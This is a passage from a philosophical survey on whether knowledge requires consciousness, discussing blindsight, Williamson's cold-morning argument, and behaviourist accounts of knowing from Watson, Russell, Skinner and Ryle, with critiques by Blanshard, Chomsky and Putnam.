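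Block's superblindsighter does form beliefs about the blind area without prompting, and he seems to know that there is a line there. Smithies denies that he knows this if he has no evidence that he is reliable. On Smithies's view, becoming disposed to believe something does not make it reasonable to believe it, so the superblindsighter is worse off than the ordinary patient because he believes things without justification. After a long run of successes, he can reason as the patient does: "I am inclined to say there is a line, I am usually right, so there is probably a line." Smithies grants that this gives him knowledge. But the man knows about his inclination by introspection and about his record from experience, so the unconscious information supplies none of his evidence. Both sides therefore agree that he knows after many correct answers, and disagree only about how he knows.

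The philosopher Jessie Munton asked Smithies about a superblindsighter who comes to associate a faint feeling with his correct beliefs. Smithies replied that a feeling of confidence can itself be unjustified, so it cannot justify a belief unless something else justifies the feeling. Seeing a line needs no such support. On his view, then, an experience can justify a belief on its own only if it presents the world as being a certain way.

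Smithies's deeper argument is that visual experience justifies beliefs about itself as well as beliefs about the world. If it looks to you as if there is a line in front of you, and you have no reason for doubt, your experience justifies you in believing that there is a line. By introspection, you also have justification to believe that it looks that way. Smithies thinks you can work out by reflection alone that its looking that way justifies the belief that there is a line, so you have justification to believe that you have justification. Unconscious information does not justify beliefs about itself in this way. If it could still justify a belief about the world, a patient might have justification to believe "there is a line there, and I have no justification to believe that there is." Smithies calls such thoughts "abominable conjunctions" and argues that nobody could have justification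 to believe one.

### Rules of grammar that speakers cannot state

Native speakers of English take "him" in "John thinks that Bill admires him" to refer to John or someone else, but not Bill. They have done so since childhood, though few could state the rule. Linguists often credit speakers with tacit knowledge of such rules, meaning that speakers represent the rules unconsciously and use them to understand sentences. If this is literally knowledge, most speakers know rules that they could never bring to consciousness.

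Smithies denies that a speaker's unconscious grasp of grammatical rules is knowledge, or even belief. He calls such states "subdoxastic", which means below the level of belief. A linguist might defend a mistaken theory of pronouns while unconsciously following the correct rule, like everyone else. Her theory would be false, but she would not be irrational, as she would be if she held two contradictory beliefs, because the rules of grammar in her head do not have to be consistent with her beliefs. Smithies's explanation is that she is not disposed to judge consciously that the rule holds. If she later reads the correct rule in a textbook and accepts it, her judgement merely coincides with what she represented all along.

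The philosopher Stephen Stich had offered a different explanation, that subdoxastic states do not combine with a person's beliefs in inference. Smithies compares the two explanations by imagining two cases in which they lead to different conclusions. In both, a man believes that if a certain rule holds, Chomsky is mistaken. In the first case, he would consciously judge that the rule holds but would not infer that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies calls him irrational, and takes this to show that he believes the rule holds even though he doesn't reason from it. In the second case, the man would never judge that the rule holds, yet he infers that Chomsky is mistaken. Smithies thinks this is irrational too, because the man has drawn a conclusion from something he would not accept. So a state can be used in inference without being a belief.

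Smithies's verdict on the man who makes the inference can be challenged. It is odd to draw a conclusion from something one would never consciously accept. But if the rule in the man's head is correct, and he can combine it freely with everything else he believes, one could equally say that he believes the rule and is peculiarly unable to bring it to mind. Smithies's verdict follows only on the disputed assumption that conscious judgement settles which premises a person accepts.

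Speakers do know that "him" does not refer to Bill, and they know it immediately, without inferring it. It is not obvious what justifies this belief on Smithies's view. The rule cannot justify it, because the rule is unconscious, and he denies that a mere feeling that something is so can justify a belief the way visual experience does. He might say that speakers hear the sentence as having that meaning, which would make their justification perceptual.

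### Reliability and unconscious evidence

Reliabilists reject the second step of the zombie argument because they hold that a reliable process is enough for knowledge, with or without conscious experience. On this view, the superblindsighter knows from the first day, and a zombie whose eyes and memory worked as well as ours would also know things, provided that it had beliefs.

Smithies's answer, as Kriegel reports it, appeals to a problem that Stewart Cohen raised in 1984. If a brain in a vat had exactly your experiences, nearly all its beliefs about its surroundings would be false, so its ways of forming them would be unreliable. Yet it would seem to have as much justification for them as you do, since it would respond to its experience just as sensibly. The superblindsighter is reliable but has no idea why he should believe what he does. Kriegel suggests there may be two notions of justification.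 The brain in the vat has first-person justification, because its beliefs make sense from its own point of view, while the superblindsighter has third-person justification, because an observer who understood his visual system could see that his beliefs are worth holding.

If so, the question is which of the two is required for knowledge. The brain in the vat does not help to answer it, because its beliefs are false and so are not knowledge, however sensible it is. But the superblindsighter's beliefs are true, and not by accident. Eric Thomson, who argued with Smithies in the comments on the Brains Blog, thought it most natural to say that *we* know the man's beliefs are justified even if he does not. The man could admit that he doesn't know whether he is justified or where the belief comes from. Smithies replied that it is irrational to keep a belief while undecided about whether it is justified.

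Berger, in *Perceptual Consciousness Plays No Epistemic Role*, goes further than most reliabilists in treating unconscious perception as a source of evidence. He discusses a blindsight patient who walked round obstacles that he said he could not see. Because the patient moved slowly and deliberately, not by reflex, Berger thinks that his unconscious perceptions led him to form unconscious beliefs about the obstacles. Berger also asks what consciousness could add. According to one leading theory, a perception is conscious when it is available to a central system that shares information across the brain. That availability might explain why a person *uses* evidence, but it is hard to see why it would make something evidence.

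Berger offers two answers to the argument from blindsight. The first accepts that the patients are less than ideally rational, because they have evidence they do not use, but they cannot help this and nobody should blame them for it. Studies of ordinary people's biases suggest that hardly anyone is ideally rational, so this conclusion is less shocking than Smithies makes it sound. But it implies that the patient has justification to believe "there is an obstacle in my path and I have no justification to believe that there is." The second answer avoids this implication. Berger suggests that conscious beliefs should fit conscious evidence and unconscious beliefs should fit unconscious evidence. The patient may then be justified in believing unconsciously that there is an obstacle and in believing consciously that he has no justification for thinking so, but never in believing both together.

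That second answer handles the abominable conjunctions well, but it makes it harder to say what the patient knows. He would know unconsciously that there is an obstacle, but at the conscious level he would be right not to believe it. This may seem to give two answers to the question of whether *he* knows. The first answer avoids this problem if some failures of rationality are blameless, which is plausible.

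Augusto (2009), in *Do Unconscious Beliefs Yield Knowledge?*, infers knowledge directly from behaviour. He takes belief to be primarily a willingness to act in a certain way, so a patient who picks out an X on the screen believes that it is an X. He counts the belief as justified if it works and does not contradict the external world. This makes unconscious knowledge easy to find, but the definition's drawbacks outweigh this advantage. A lucky guess does not contradict the external world either, and Augusto himself says that his definition makes the separate requirement of truth redundant.

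Silva's suggestion that beings without experience could be aware of facts is more careful. His definition of awareness requires reliable representation but not experience. Smithies accepts that zombies can have representations, though he could still deny that they have the necessary concepts. Silva also holds that being aware of a fact gives one a reason to believe it, whereas Smithies holds that nothing in a zombie could give it a reason for anything.

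### What would be missing from a zombie world

A zombie's intellectual life may lack other valuable things besides knowledge. Kriegel asks which of four goods a world of zombies would contain: justification, truth, acquaintance and understanding.

The argument that justification requires experience starts from a regress. One belief can justify another only if it is justified itself, so something must justify beliefs without needing justification. If only experience can do that, a zombie world contains no justified beliefs. Reliabilists deny that only experience can do it. Kriegel tentatively responds by limiting the argument to first-person justification, so zombies could still have third-person justification.

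Kriegel treats truth as something good about a thinker's beliefs, and he doubts whether zombies have any definite beliefs. Truth in this sense could therefore depend on consciousness, even though the facts would be the same with nobody there to experience them. He draws on Tim Crane's observation that there seems to be no answer to how many unconscious beliefs you have, whereas there is an answer, however hard to find, to how many conscious judgements you made over lunch yesterday. Kriegel concludes that unconscious belief is a kind of soup, which we can divide up in many equally good ways, and that a zombie would have only the soup. This conclusion seems too strong. A zombie might still have beliefs even if there were no exact number of them, just as Wales has hills even though people can divide up the high ground in different ways and get different counts.

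Acquaintance is what a zombie would most clearly lack. Suppose two people know all the same facts about the taste of mango, but only one has tasted it. Kriegel agrees with Anna Giustina that the one who has tasted it is better off intellectually, and a zombie could never be in her position. McGinn, in *On Knowledge, Consciousness, and Philosophy*, also counts feeling pain as a way of knowing what pain is. He adds that it is unclear whether a zombie knows anything, but allows that there are unconscious ways of knowing. Lacking acquaintance would not by itself stop a zombie from knowing that a shop is shut.

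Kriegel borrows an example of understanding from David Bourget. Many people know that the sun is about 1.3 million times bigger than the earth without really grasping it. Then someone shows them a basketball next to an apple seed and says that this is the difference in size. They get no new evidence for the figure, but they grasp it better, and Bourget holds that this grasp consists in a conscious experience. A sceptic would ask what the grasp enables them to do. It might help them to draw the earth and the sun to scale, but a zombie that had looked at the same basketball and seed would draw them just as well. The zombie would therefore understand if understanding is the ability, but not if it is the experience of things falling into place.

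### The cold morning

Smithies's argument about abominable conjunctions relies on a close connection between having a justification and being able to find out that one has it. Williamson's best-known argument, from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), challenges this connection even when someone is plainly having an experience. In his example, a woman feels freezing cold at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon, attending all morning to how cold she feels. The morning can be divided into moments a millisecond apart, from t₀ at dawn to tₙ at noon. Her feelings change so slowly that she cannot notice any difference from one moment to the next.

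It is tempting to think that nobody can feel cold without being in a position to know it. Williamson calls a condition "luminous" if it is like this. Since the woman is attending to how she feels, she will know whatever she is in a position to know about it. So if feeling cold is luminous, the following holds for every moment:

(1) If she feels cold at tᵢ, then she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold.

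Williamson also argues for this:

(2) If she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, then she feels cold at tᵢ₊₁.

The reason for (2) is that knowledge requires reliability. A millisecond later she feels almost exactly the same and is almost exactly as confident that she feels cold. If she no longer felt cold by then, that confidence would be misplaced, and her confidence a millisecond earlier would have been too close to error to count as knowledge.

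She feels cold at t₀, so she knows it by (1), and she still feels cold at t₁ by (2). Repeating these steps through the morning leads to the conclusion that she feels cold at noon, when in fact she feels hot. Williamson keeps (2) and rejects (1), so there must be a moment when she feels cold and is not in a position to know it. He argues that (2) rests on her limited powers of discrimination, which would be just as limited if "cold" had a perfectly sharp boundary. He therefore doesn't blame the vagueness of the word, although the argument resembles the ancient puzzle about removing grains from a heap one at a time.

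Williamson's reasoning also applies to knowledge itself. Suppose a woman knows at dawn that she feels cold, and at noon she does not know it, because it is no longer true. If she always knew that she knew it whenever she did, she could not lose the knowledge between one millisecond and the next, and she would still have it at noon. So at some point she knows that she feels cold without being in a position to know that she knows. If Williamson is right, then the KK principle, which says that whoever knows something also knows that they know it, is false.

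Logicians express the point by saying that a person knows something if it is true in every situation she cannot rule out. The KK principle holds if, whenever she cannot rule out B in situation A, and could not rule out C in situation B, she also cannot rule out C in situation A. This condition fails on the cold morning, because she cannot tell neighbouring moments apart but can tell dawn from noon. Augusto notes that in T, a standard logic of knowledge, someone can consistently know something without knowing that she knows it.

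None of this shows that there can be knowledge without experience. The woman is conscious throughout, but at the crucial moment she lacks knowledge about her own state. The case does challenge the idea that experience is special because the person having it can always tell that she is.

In his book, Smithies replies by distinguishing having justification from being able to use it. On his view, the woman's experience fully justifies the belief that she feels cold even in the last millisecond in which she feels cold, but her powers of discrimination are too coarse for her to form that belief reliably. So Williamson has shown a limit on the beliefs that people like us can reliably form, and experience may still always supply justification for beliefs about itself.

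The answer is consistent, but it weakens the argument from blindsight. On that argument, patients who had evidence and did not use it would be failing in rationality, and it seemed absurd to say that they were. On this answer, the woman has a justification that she cannot properly use, yet nobody would call her unreasonable. If she is not to blame for that failure, the patients may not be to blame for theirs, which is Berger's first reply.

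The dispute depends on the premise that anyone who has justification to believe something also has justification to believe that she has it. Reliabilists have no reason to concede unless they accept this premise, which makes it hard to see how a zombie, or a superblindsighter on his first day, could know anything. The premise is attractive because it seems that a person should be able to tell what entitles her to her beliefs. But Smithies says that birds can know things through conscious perception, and he should, since denying it would set the standard for knowledge far too high. Suppose that the pigeon does experience red and has justification to believe that the red key is lit. The premise implies that it also has justification to believe that it has this justification, which is a thought no pigeon could form. Smithies can say that the pigeon has this further justification but cannot use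 it. But then the premise no longer requires a knower to be able to tell anything about her own entitlement, so it becomes a much less appealing reason to deny that the superblindsighter has knowledge.

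## Behaviourist accounts of knowing

Behaviourists thought philosophers had gone wrong by treating knowing as an inner act, which each of us observes in ourselves and can only guess at in others. They proposed to describe what organisms do and under what conditions, and then see how much of knowing that description left out. Anyone who defines knowing by behaviour has to say that a zombie, which would behave exactly as a person does but without consciousness, would know whatever that person knows.

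### Thought as silent speech

The American psychologist John B. Watson, who launched behaviourism in 1913, had an obvious difficulty explaining how people think while sitting still. In *Image and Affection in Behavior*, he counted mental images as the more serious of two obstacles to his programme. If people think in images, a psychologist who studies only behaviour cannot observe their thinking. Watson answered that thinking is mostly talking to oneself, with movements of the throat and tongue too slight for anyone else to notice. Otis (1920), in *Do We Think?*, complained that Watson had simply defined thinking as "subvocal talking", which assumes without argument that thinking in the ordinary sense is talking of this kind.

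In *Is Thinking Merely the Action of Language Mechanisms?*, Watson (1920) withdrew the simplest version of the theory. He now said that a person thinks with his whole body, much as a tennis player plays with his whole body, even though cutting a few muscles in his right arm would reduce him to a novice. He believed that deaf people who sign think largely with their hands. He suggested tying down a signer's fingers and arms and then giving him an arithmetic problem, an experiment that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried.

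Watson could not see these hidden movements, so he had to infer them. He imagined watching a friend fail for two minutes to open a cigarette case with a secret spring, then leaving him alone with it. If the friend came out half an hour later with the case open, we would assume he had kept fiddling with it in the same way. Watson thought we should reason similarly about a man who is asked how he would live if he lost both arms, sits motionless for an hour and then gives a sensible reply. People who solve problems aloud make false starts and go back to the beginning, like a rat in a maze, and the silent man has presumably been doing the same under his breath.

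This is a fair reason to think some silent thinking is silent speech, and Watson had a little direct evidence. His colleague Karl Lashley recorded people's tongue movements while they whispered a sentence and then while they only thought it. The two tracings had the same shape, though the second was smaller. But when Lashley gave people other work to do before asking them to think the sentence, the tracings no longer matched in any obvious way. If thinking the same sentence can involve quite different tongue movements, those movements are unlikely to *be* the thought.

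### The rat and the multiplication table

Watson's theory was about thinking, and behaviourists tended to avoid the word "knowledge". Bertrand Russell considered knowledge from their standpoint in 1927. He observed that examiners already test knowledge by behaviour, and he wanted to find out whether there is more to knowledge than behaviour.

Russell began with the simplest case, holding that an animal in some sense "knows" a stimulus if it reacts differently when the stimulus is present. He accepted that, by this standard, a thermometer knows the temperature. He called this sensitivity the germ of knowledge and reserved knowledge in a fuller sense for creatures that learn. He saw no important difference between a rat that knows the way out of a maze it has learnt and a boy who knows the multiplication table because he has learnt certain verbal reactions.

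Russell needed to say what the rat is trying to do in order to say what it has learnt, so he defined desire by behaviour as well. For him, saying that a hungry animal desires food means that it moves about restlessly until it finds food, eats, and becomes quiet. An animal's response then shows knowledge if it leads by the quickest or easiest route to what the animal desires. Knowledge in this sense comes in degrees, which Russell proposed to measure by dividing the time the rat took on its first trial by the time it takes now. A rat whose time has fallen from 200 seconds to 20 would score ten.

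This definition makes what someone knows depend on what they are trying to do. On a bus in Whitehall, a passenger asked Russell what a certain building was, and Russell told him it was the Foreign Office. The man, a former British consul in South America who was in London for the first time, objected that the Foreign Office was in Downing Street. Russell decided that the man knew where the Foreign Office was for the purpose of sending it a letter, but not for walking to it. This seems right, though a critic could equally say that the man knew one fact about the building, its address, but not another, what it looked like.

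The definition fits less well when the knower has no goal. Russell first suggested that knowing Columbus crossed the Atlantic in 1492 means that writing this down gets us through examinations, as the right turnings get the rat to its food. He conceded that we mean more than this, including that there is good historical evidence, and he expected readers to object that Columbus really did cross in 1492. He thought the objection had some merit but put it off until he had discussed the physical world. The objection is important because a false date would get us through just as well if the examiner believed it too.

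On this account, a pupil who can recite the quadratic formula but not use it has little claim to know it. Russell said that a child who calls the right shapes "triangles" satisfies a sensible examiner, whereas one might teach a parrot to recite the definition. Understanding an equation such as (x + y)² = x² + 2xy + y² means reacting to the form of the two sides and perceiving that it is the same. Russell did not think this was a complete account of knowledge. The Spectator (1927), reviewing his book, agreed that behaviourism is one-sided because it observes people only from outside.

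### Possessing behaviour

B. F. Skinner, the most influential of the later behaviourists, thought that behaviour could be explained completely from the outside. His explanations rest on reinforcement, which occurs when a consequence makes the behaviour that produced it more likely. Grain reinforces pecking, for example, if getting grain for pecking makes a pigeon peck more often. The "contingencies" of reinforcement are the conditions that link behaviour to its consequences. For instance, a pigeon might get grain only if it pecks a key while the key is red.

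We say that a baby knows how to cry and that a child knows how to ride a tricycle. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 9*, Skinner points out that our evidence is simply that they do these things. When we say that they possess knowledge, our evidence is that "they possess behavior". In the Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 14* (2022), he goes further and says that we can *define* "knowledge" by the behaviour from which we infer it, and can then teach that behaviour directly. The definition needs an argument, since a doctor infers measles from the spots but does not define measles as having spots.

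A sleeping bookkeeper still knows that seven eights are fifty-six, though she is not behaving in any relevant way. According to *Self-Knowledge as Interbehavior* (Hayes and Fryling, 2013), Skinner explained such cases by treating knowledge as *potential* behaviour. On his view, her schooling changed her and the change has lasted. He denied that she stores a record of the fact and looks it up when she needs it.

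Skinner (1989), in *The Origins of Cognitive Thought*, makes the same point about a rat that presses a lever and gets food. Cognitive psychologists say that the rat has learnt and stored the rule "pressing the lever produces food". Skinner replies that this sentence is the experimenter's description of the apparatus, and that there is no reason to think the rat formulates it. In his view, the contingencies have simply changed the rat. He may be right that the rat has no sentence in its head, but the rat could still represent the connection between lever and food in some other way, as a map represents the position of a church without stating it.

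Skinner also tried to explain why we so naturally credit animals with thoughts. He trained a hungry pigeon to turn clockwise in front of some students and asked them to write down what they had seen. They wrote that the pigeon "hoped" the food would come back, "felt" that its action would bring food, and so on. They had actually seen that food followed turning and that the pigeon turned more often and more skilfully. Skinner thought the students were describing what they would have felt themselves. But they had learnt the words "hope" and "expect" from people who could see no more of their inner lives than they could see of the pigeon's, so in his view applying the words easily was no sign of insight.

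In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he replied to the philosopher Brand Blanshard (1967) that it "adds nothing" to say a pigeon pecks because it knows it will get food. On his view, we may say that the pigeon knows which key to peck as long as we are reporting what training has done to it, but we are wrong to offer that knowledge as the cause of the pecking.

Skinner treats understanding similarly. In a passage posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2017), he says that a listener has understood a speaker in a simple sense if the listener can repeat what the speaker said, and in a more complex sense if the listener responds appropriately. The pupil understands the quadratic formula only in the simple sense.

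### Awareness as a social product

Skinner called his position radical behaviourism. He held that private events, such as toothaches, are real and that a science of behaviour must deal with them. Some other behaviourists excluded these events from science because only one person can observe them. Skinner did not think the skin was an important boundary. He regarded what happens inside it as more behaviour and stimuli, which need the same kind of explanation as the rest.

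Skinner gives the example of a gymnast turning a handspring. She has to respond at each moment to pressure on her hands, the position of her limbs and the pull of her muscles. These stimuli control what she does, and she learns to respond to them properly because she falls over if she does not. No one needs to describe them to her, and she may be unaware of them however skilful she becomes. According to Skinner, being aware of what is happening in the handspring means responding to it in a further way, such as by naming or describing it, and she would have no reason to do that if other people had not taught her.

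People teach a speaker to describe her own behaviour or its causes by asking questions such as "What are you doing?", "Why did you do that?" and "How do you know?", and by rewarding good answers. Skinner called such a group a verbal community, and he called the resulting awareness a social product. Someone may learn to describe what she did without being able to say why she did it, and Skinner thought this was often because of punishment. A man who hurries to a friend with bad news will readily notice that he is passing on useful information, but not that he enjoys hurting his friend, because people would blame him for that.

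Seeing works in the same way. A pigeon sees the red key in that it behaves differently when the key is red. Seeing *that one is seeing* red requires something more, and Skinner held that one can learn this only from a verbal community.

In his account, awareness is verbal but knowing need not be, so an animal can know things without being aware that it does. He thinks most human knowledge is like this too. In his view, all behaviour is basically unconscious, because contingencies shape it whether or not anyone notices them. People can even learn to make a movement too slight for them to perceive, as in Ralph Hefferline's experiment with thumb twitches. When someone asked him how a behaviourist could explain the unconscious, he answered that only consciousness needed explaining.

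Skinner did not always keep to this division. In his account of the handspring, he groups "knowing" with "being aware of" and treats both as matters of description. Hayes and Fryling read him as eventually holding that to know something is to be able to talk about it. The clearest way to reconcile the passages is to distinguish knowing *how to turn* a handspring, which takes no words, from knowing *what one is doing* in turning it, which does take words.

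Skinner also uses "awareness" more narrowly than most people do. In his sense, a dog that limps and licks a paw with a thorn in it is responding to a painful stimulus but is not aware that it is in pain, because nobody has taught it to describe itself. He may be right about that, but most people who ask whether a dog is conscious want to know whether the thorn hurts, and they cannot learn that from an account of self-description.

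### Why private events are harder to know

Skinner concluded from his account of learning that people know their own minds less well than they know other things, whereas philosophers since Descartes have usually thought that people know their own minds best.

A child learns to tell red from orange because adults can see the colours. They approve when she says "red" to a red brick and correct her when she says it to an orange one. They cannot teach her to distinguish diffidence from embarrassment nearly as well, because they cannot see which she is feeling and so cannot be sure when to approve. They have to rely on public clues. *Psychology as a Science of Subject and Comportment* explains that when adults see that a child has been hit, they say that it hurts, and so teach her a word for what she feels. Such clues are only roughly connected with the feeling, so the child learns an inexact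 vocabulary for her feelings. She remains a poor judge of them as an adult, even though she is in closer contact with them than anyone else is.

The argument explains why people disagree much more about whether what they feel is a wish or a resolution than about whether a brick is red. But it depends on the premise that we can tell things apart only after differential reinforcement, that is, reinforcement for responding to them in different ways. Skinner said we have reason to believe that a child will not see two colours as different until this has happened. He also says, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 20* (2023), that we would probably know nothing at all if we were not forced to. The premise is an empirical claim, and studies of infants could refute it.

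Even if the premise is true, the gymnast is a counterexample to the general conclusion. When she misjudges her balance she falls, and this corrects her far more reliably than any teacher corrects a child's talk about embarrassment. She knows some private stimuli extremely well, in the sense of "knowing" illustrated by a pigeon's pecking. Skinner shows that people describe private events less well than public ones, but this means they know them less well only if knowing is describing.

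### Ryle's regress

Ryle reached similar conclusions without any theory of reinforcement. He attacked the intellectualist view, on which a chess player moves intelligently because she first considers a truth about how to play and then acts on it.

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argued that this leads to a regress. One can consider a truth intelligently or stupidly. The chess player might think of a principle that is true but has no bearing on her position. If every intelligent act needs an earlier intelligent act of considering, then to consider the right principle she must first consider something else, such as a truth about which principles to think of. That act needs another before it, and so on, so she could never make a move. Since people do act intelligently, some intelligent acts must occur without an earlier intelligent act of considering.

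Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, uses the example of assembling an IKEA bed. A handy buyer may manage without the instructions. Even a first-time buyer, who follows them and so seems to fit the view that Ryle rejected, must also apply them, by recognising which bolt the diagram shows and noticing when he has a panel upside down. A second leaflet on how to follow the first would also have to be applied.

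In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that the regress does not show that know-how is different from knowledge of facts. Ryle needs to assume that people use know-how in everything they do, and that they must consider a fact before using their knowledge of it. The first assumption is false of digestion, since people digest food without knowing how to, and is plausible only for things people do intentionally. The second is false if considering a fact is an intentional act. In an example they take from Carl Ginet, a man gets through a door by turning the knob and pushing. He uses his knowledge that this is how the door opens without stopping to think it. If "considering" instead means something that simply happens when he uses his knowledge, it needs no know-how of its own. Either way, the regress stops. Stanley and Williamson also argued that knowing how to swim is like knowing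 where to park, in that each is knowledge of a fact that answers a question.

They are right that the regress threatens only prior *acts* of considering. The gymnast may still know facts about handsprings that guide her without her first considering them. Ryle's defenders think this changes the subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the intellectualist cannot appeal to states of grasping truths, or to mental representations, without begging the question against him. That describes the disagreement fairly, but it does not show that there are no such states. Ryle's example of the student still shows that a truth is no use to someone who cannot apply it. Stanley and Williamson try to answer this point by appealing to the practical mode of presentation, which their critics find obscure.

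Ryle also had a stricter standard for intelligence than Skinner. He said that we do not call a clock intelligent for keeping good time, or a well-drilled circus seal for performing its tricks perfectly. We reserve the word for those who are responsible for their performance, who notice their mistakes and adjust to something new. By this standard, the pigeon's record of correct pecks is not enough, and we would also want to know what it does when the task changes.

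### Does knowing explain what people do?

Blanshard disagreed with Skinner about consciousness in general. He argued that there are conscious events distinct from anything physical, that denying them conflicts with science, and that practical life would make no sense if behaviourism were true.

Blanshard used pain to support the first claim. We can ask how fast a particle is moving and in what direction, but it makes no sense to ask this about a toothache, and no movement is excruciating. Skinner answered that we call pains dull or sharp because dull or sharp objects cause them, and that "excruciating" comes from crucifixion. Blanshard replied that dull headaches do not normally come from dull objects, and that even if they did, a cause need not resemble its effect. He clearly won this exchange, but his argument from pain is not conclusive, because two very different descriptions can pick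 out the same thing, as with Williamson's gold tooth.

Skinner had more trouble explaining mental images. Blanshard could picture Einstein clearly, down to the white hair and wrinkles. The image was not in the room, and no surgeon would find it in his head, so he asked where a behaviourist could say it was. Skinner replied that there is no image, and that when we picture Einstein we repeat what we did when we looked at him. On this view, a drunkard who sees bats' heads coming out of the wallpaper is behaving as he would if they were there. Blanshard objected that one cannot see without seeing something. Skinner's idea is better than Blanshard allowed, because it removes the need to find a place for imaginary bats, but Skinner could not say what the behaviour of seeing is. He admitted that pecking a coloured disc is not seeing its colour, and that naming the colour is no closer to seeing it.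 He could only suggest that seeing is something common to many such responses.

Blanshard and Skinner's disagreement about causes bears most directly on knowledge. Blanshard said that if behaviourism were true, Newton's ideas about gravity would never have affected what he wrote. Skinner accepted this. He said that we infer Newton's ideas from what Newton said and wrote, and that Newton himself also knew of things he *almost* wrote. But in Skinner's view, the sentences Newton kept to himself did not cause the ones he published, because something in his history and surroundings caused both. If Skinner is right, nobody closes a window because she knows that it is raining.

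Blanshard thought that Skinner was merely skipping a link. If one event causes a second and the second causes a third, we can connect the first directly with the third, but the second still happened and still caused the third. A car needs its engine even though every stroke of the engine has earlier causes. This is a good reply to someone who says that we can ignore what comes between training and action, but Skinner was making the stronger claim that the private event is a side effect of whatever causes the action, and not a link in the chain. Yet he did not hold to this consistently. By 1989, he was describing thinking as doing something that makes other behaviour possible, as when we look up a telephone number before making a call. He also allowed that thinking can be private. If some of this preparation can be silent, then private events can help to cause public ones. For example, working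 out in one's head that the last train has gone can be part of the reason why one calls a taxi.

### Knowledge that does not show

If knowledge is potential behaviour, a behaviourist should be able to say which behaviour. Chomsky (1959), in *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, argued that Skinner could not do this for speech. Skinner had said that someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" is responding to subtle properties of the painting. Chomsky listed other things the person might have said, such as "Clashes with the wallpaper", "Tilted", "Hideous" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?" Skinner could say that a different property of the painting controlled each remark, but we can identify that property only after hearing the remark, so we cannot use it to predict what the person will say. A stimulus in the laboratory can be a light that the experimenter switches on,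 but Chomsky said that in Skinner's account of conversation the word "stimulus" has lost its objective meaning and the stimulus has been "driven back into the organism".

Names raise a similar problem for Skinner, who held that a proper name is a response under the control of a particular person or thing. Chomsky objected that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without having been in the presence of either. He concluded that "control" was just a misleading word for reference. More generally, he thought it obvious that predicting what a complex organism will do requires knowing how it is organised inside, as well as its surroundings and history of reinforcement. That internal organisation depends partly on what the organism was born with.

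A behaviourist can reply that an explanation after the event may still be testable. If someone who has studied art says "Dutch", we can ask her about the style of other paintings and see whether she calls the Dutch ones Dutch. This is reasonable, but the test works only if she understands the question and wants to answer it truthfully. The behaviourist must then explain both.

Russell had come across the same difficulty with arsenic. A man who avoids arsenic may know that it is poisonous, or he may want to die and have been told that it is good medicine. Russell saw that we cannot tell what the man knows from his conduct unless we also know what he desires. That seems to undermine a purely behavioural definition of knowledge or desire. We can settle what a rat desires by not feeding it, but any further behaviour that we use to find out what the man desires, such as his buying a rope, will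 depend on what he believes ropes are for.

In his 1963 essay "Brains and Behavior", Hilary Putnam imagined "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to wince or cry out. They admit to pain only in a calm and pleasant voice. He then imagined people who do not even talk about pain, and whose children are born with the same attitude. They feel pain and dislike it, but no behaviour shows it. If such people are possible, pain cannot be a pattern of behaviour or even a disposition towards one. Putnam held that pain normally causes behaviour such as wincing, as a virus causes the symptoms of polio.

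A behaviourist might answer that these people would scream if they stopped wanting to hide their pain. That answer refers to what they want, so it faces the problem about arsenic. Skinner never said that pain is outward behaviour, so he could answer instead that the painful stimuli inside these people are real whether or not they respond openly. But on his account of awareness, a community that never speaks of pain could not teach anyone to notice it. These people would then be in pain without being aware of it, and it is hard to see how they could hide it. Anyone who finds Putnam's story coherent therefore has a reason to doubt that awareness of pain is a social product.

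A similar story can be told about knowledge. A spy may learn a secret, decide never to act on it, and die without telling anyone. She still knew it, and what she would have said under other conditions depends on her loyalties and fears as well as on what she knew. Behaviour is still our evidence about her, but no single piece of behaviour corresponds to knowing the secret, and the same behaviour could be produced in different ways. In principle, a machine could give all her answers by looking them up in a table.

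### Knowing as a relation

Most critics concluded that behaviourists had paid too little attention to what is inside the organism. Hayes and Fryling think that Skinner paid too much. They follow J. R. Kantor, whose "interbehavioural" psychology treats a psychological event as an interaction between a whole organism and its surroundings. Kantor wrote this as

PE = C(k, sf, rf, st, hi, md)

Here PE is the psychological event, C means that the event is a single whole, and k means that it is unique. The other symbols stand for how the object stimulates (sf), how the organism responds (rf), the setting (st), the history of earlier interactions (hi) and the medium of contact, such as light (md). No factor causes the others, and none is a state inside the organism.

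Hayes and Fryling object that Skinner's "changed organism" is as hypothetical as the storehouse of memories it replaced. They add that the changes, even if found, would belong to biology. In their own account, the past acts through present things that stand in for it. A woman walking through her old neighbourhood may "see" friends who have moved away, because the streets have taken on some of the friends' power to stimulate her. But a changed organism is difficult to do without altogether. If a trained pigeon and an untrained one face the same two keys, only the trained one will reliably peck the red key. The birds' training histories are over, so they can affect behaviour now only if they have left the birds themselves different.

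Hayes and Fryling also disagree with Skinner about what counts as knowing. They use the word only for orienting oneself to a thing, mainly by talking about it, which need not change the thing. On this definition, someone can know that a telephone is out of order whether or not she avoids using it, which seems better than saying that her knowledge consists in not trying to use it. But the pigeon, which cannot talk, would know nothing, however reliably it chose the red key. This follows only from their definition, and persuading someone who thinks the pigeon does know something would take an argument that knowledge depends on language.

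## Arguments that knowledge depends on language

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars claimed that all awareness of kinds, resemblances and facts "is a linguistic affair". If he was right, and if knowing a fact requires being aware of it, then a pigeon knows no facts about the keys it pecks, however well it chooses between them.

Sellars accepted that a pigeon or a baby can have sensations of red, and that red things can affect what it does, but he denied that having a sensation of red amounts to being aware that something is red. He thought that Locke, Berkeley and Hume all assumed that anyone who has sensations is thereby aware of what sorts of sensation they are, so they never asked how this awareness comes about. He called the assumption a form of the "myth of the given". It is tempting because we tend to imagine that a child learning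 its first language already dimly makes out a world of things and colours and only has to learn their names.

### Being able to justify what one says

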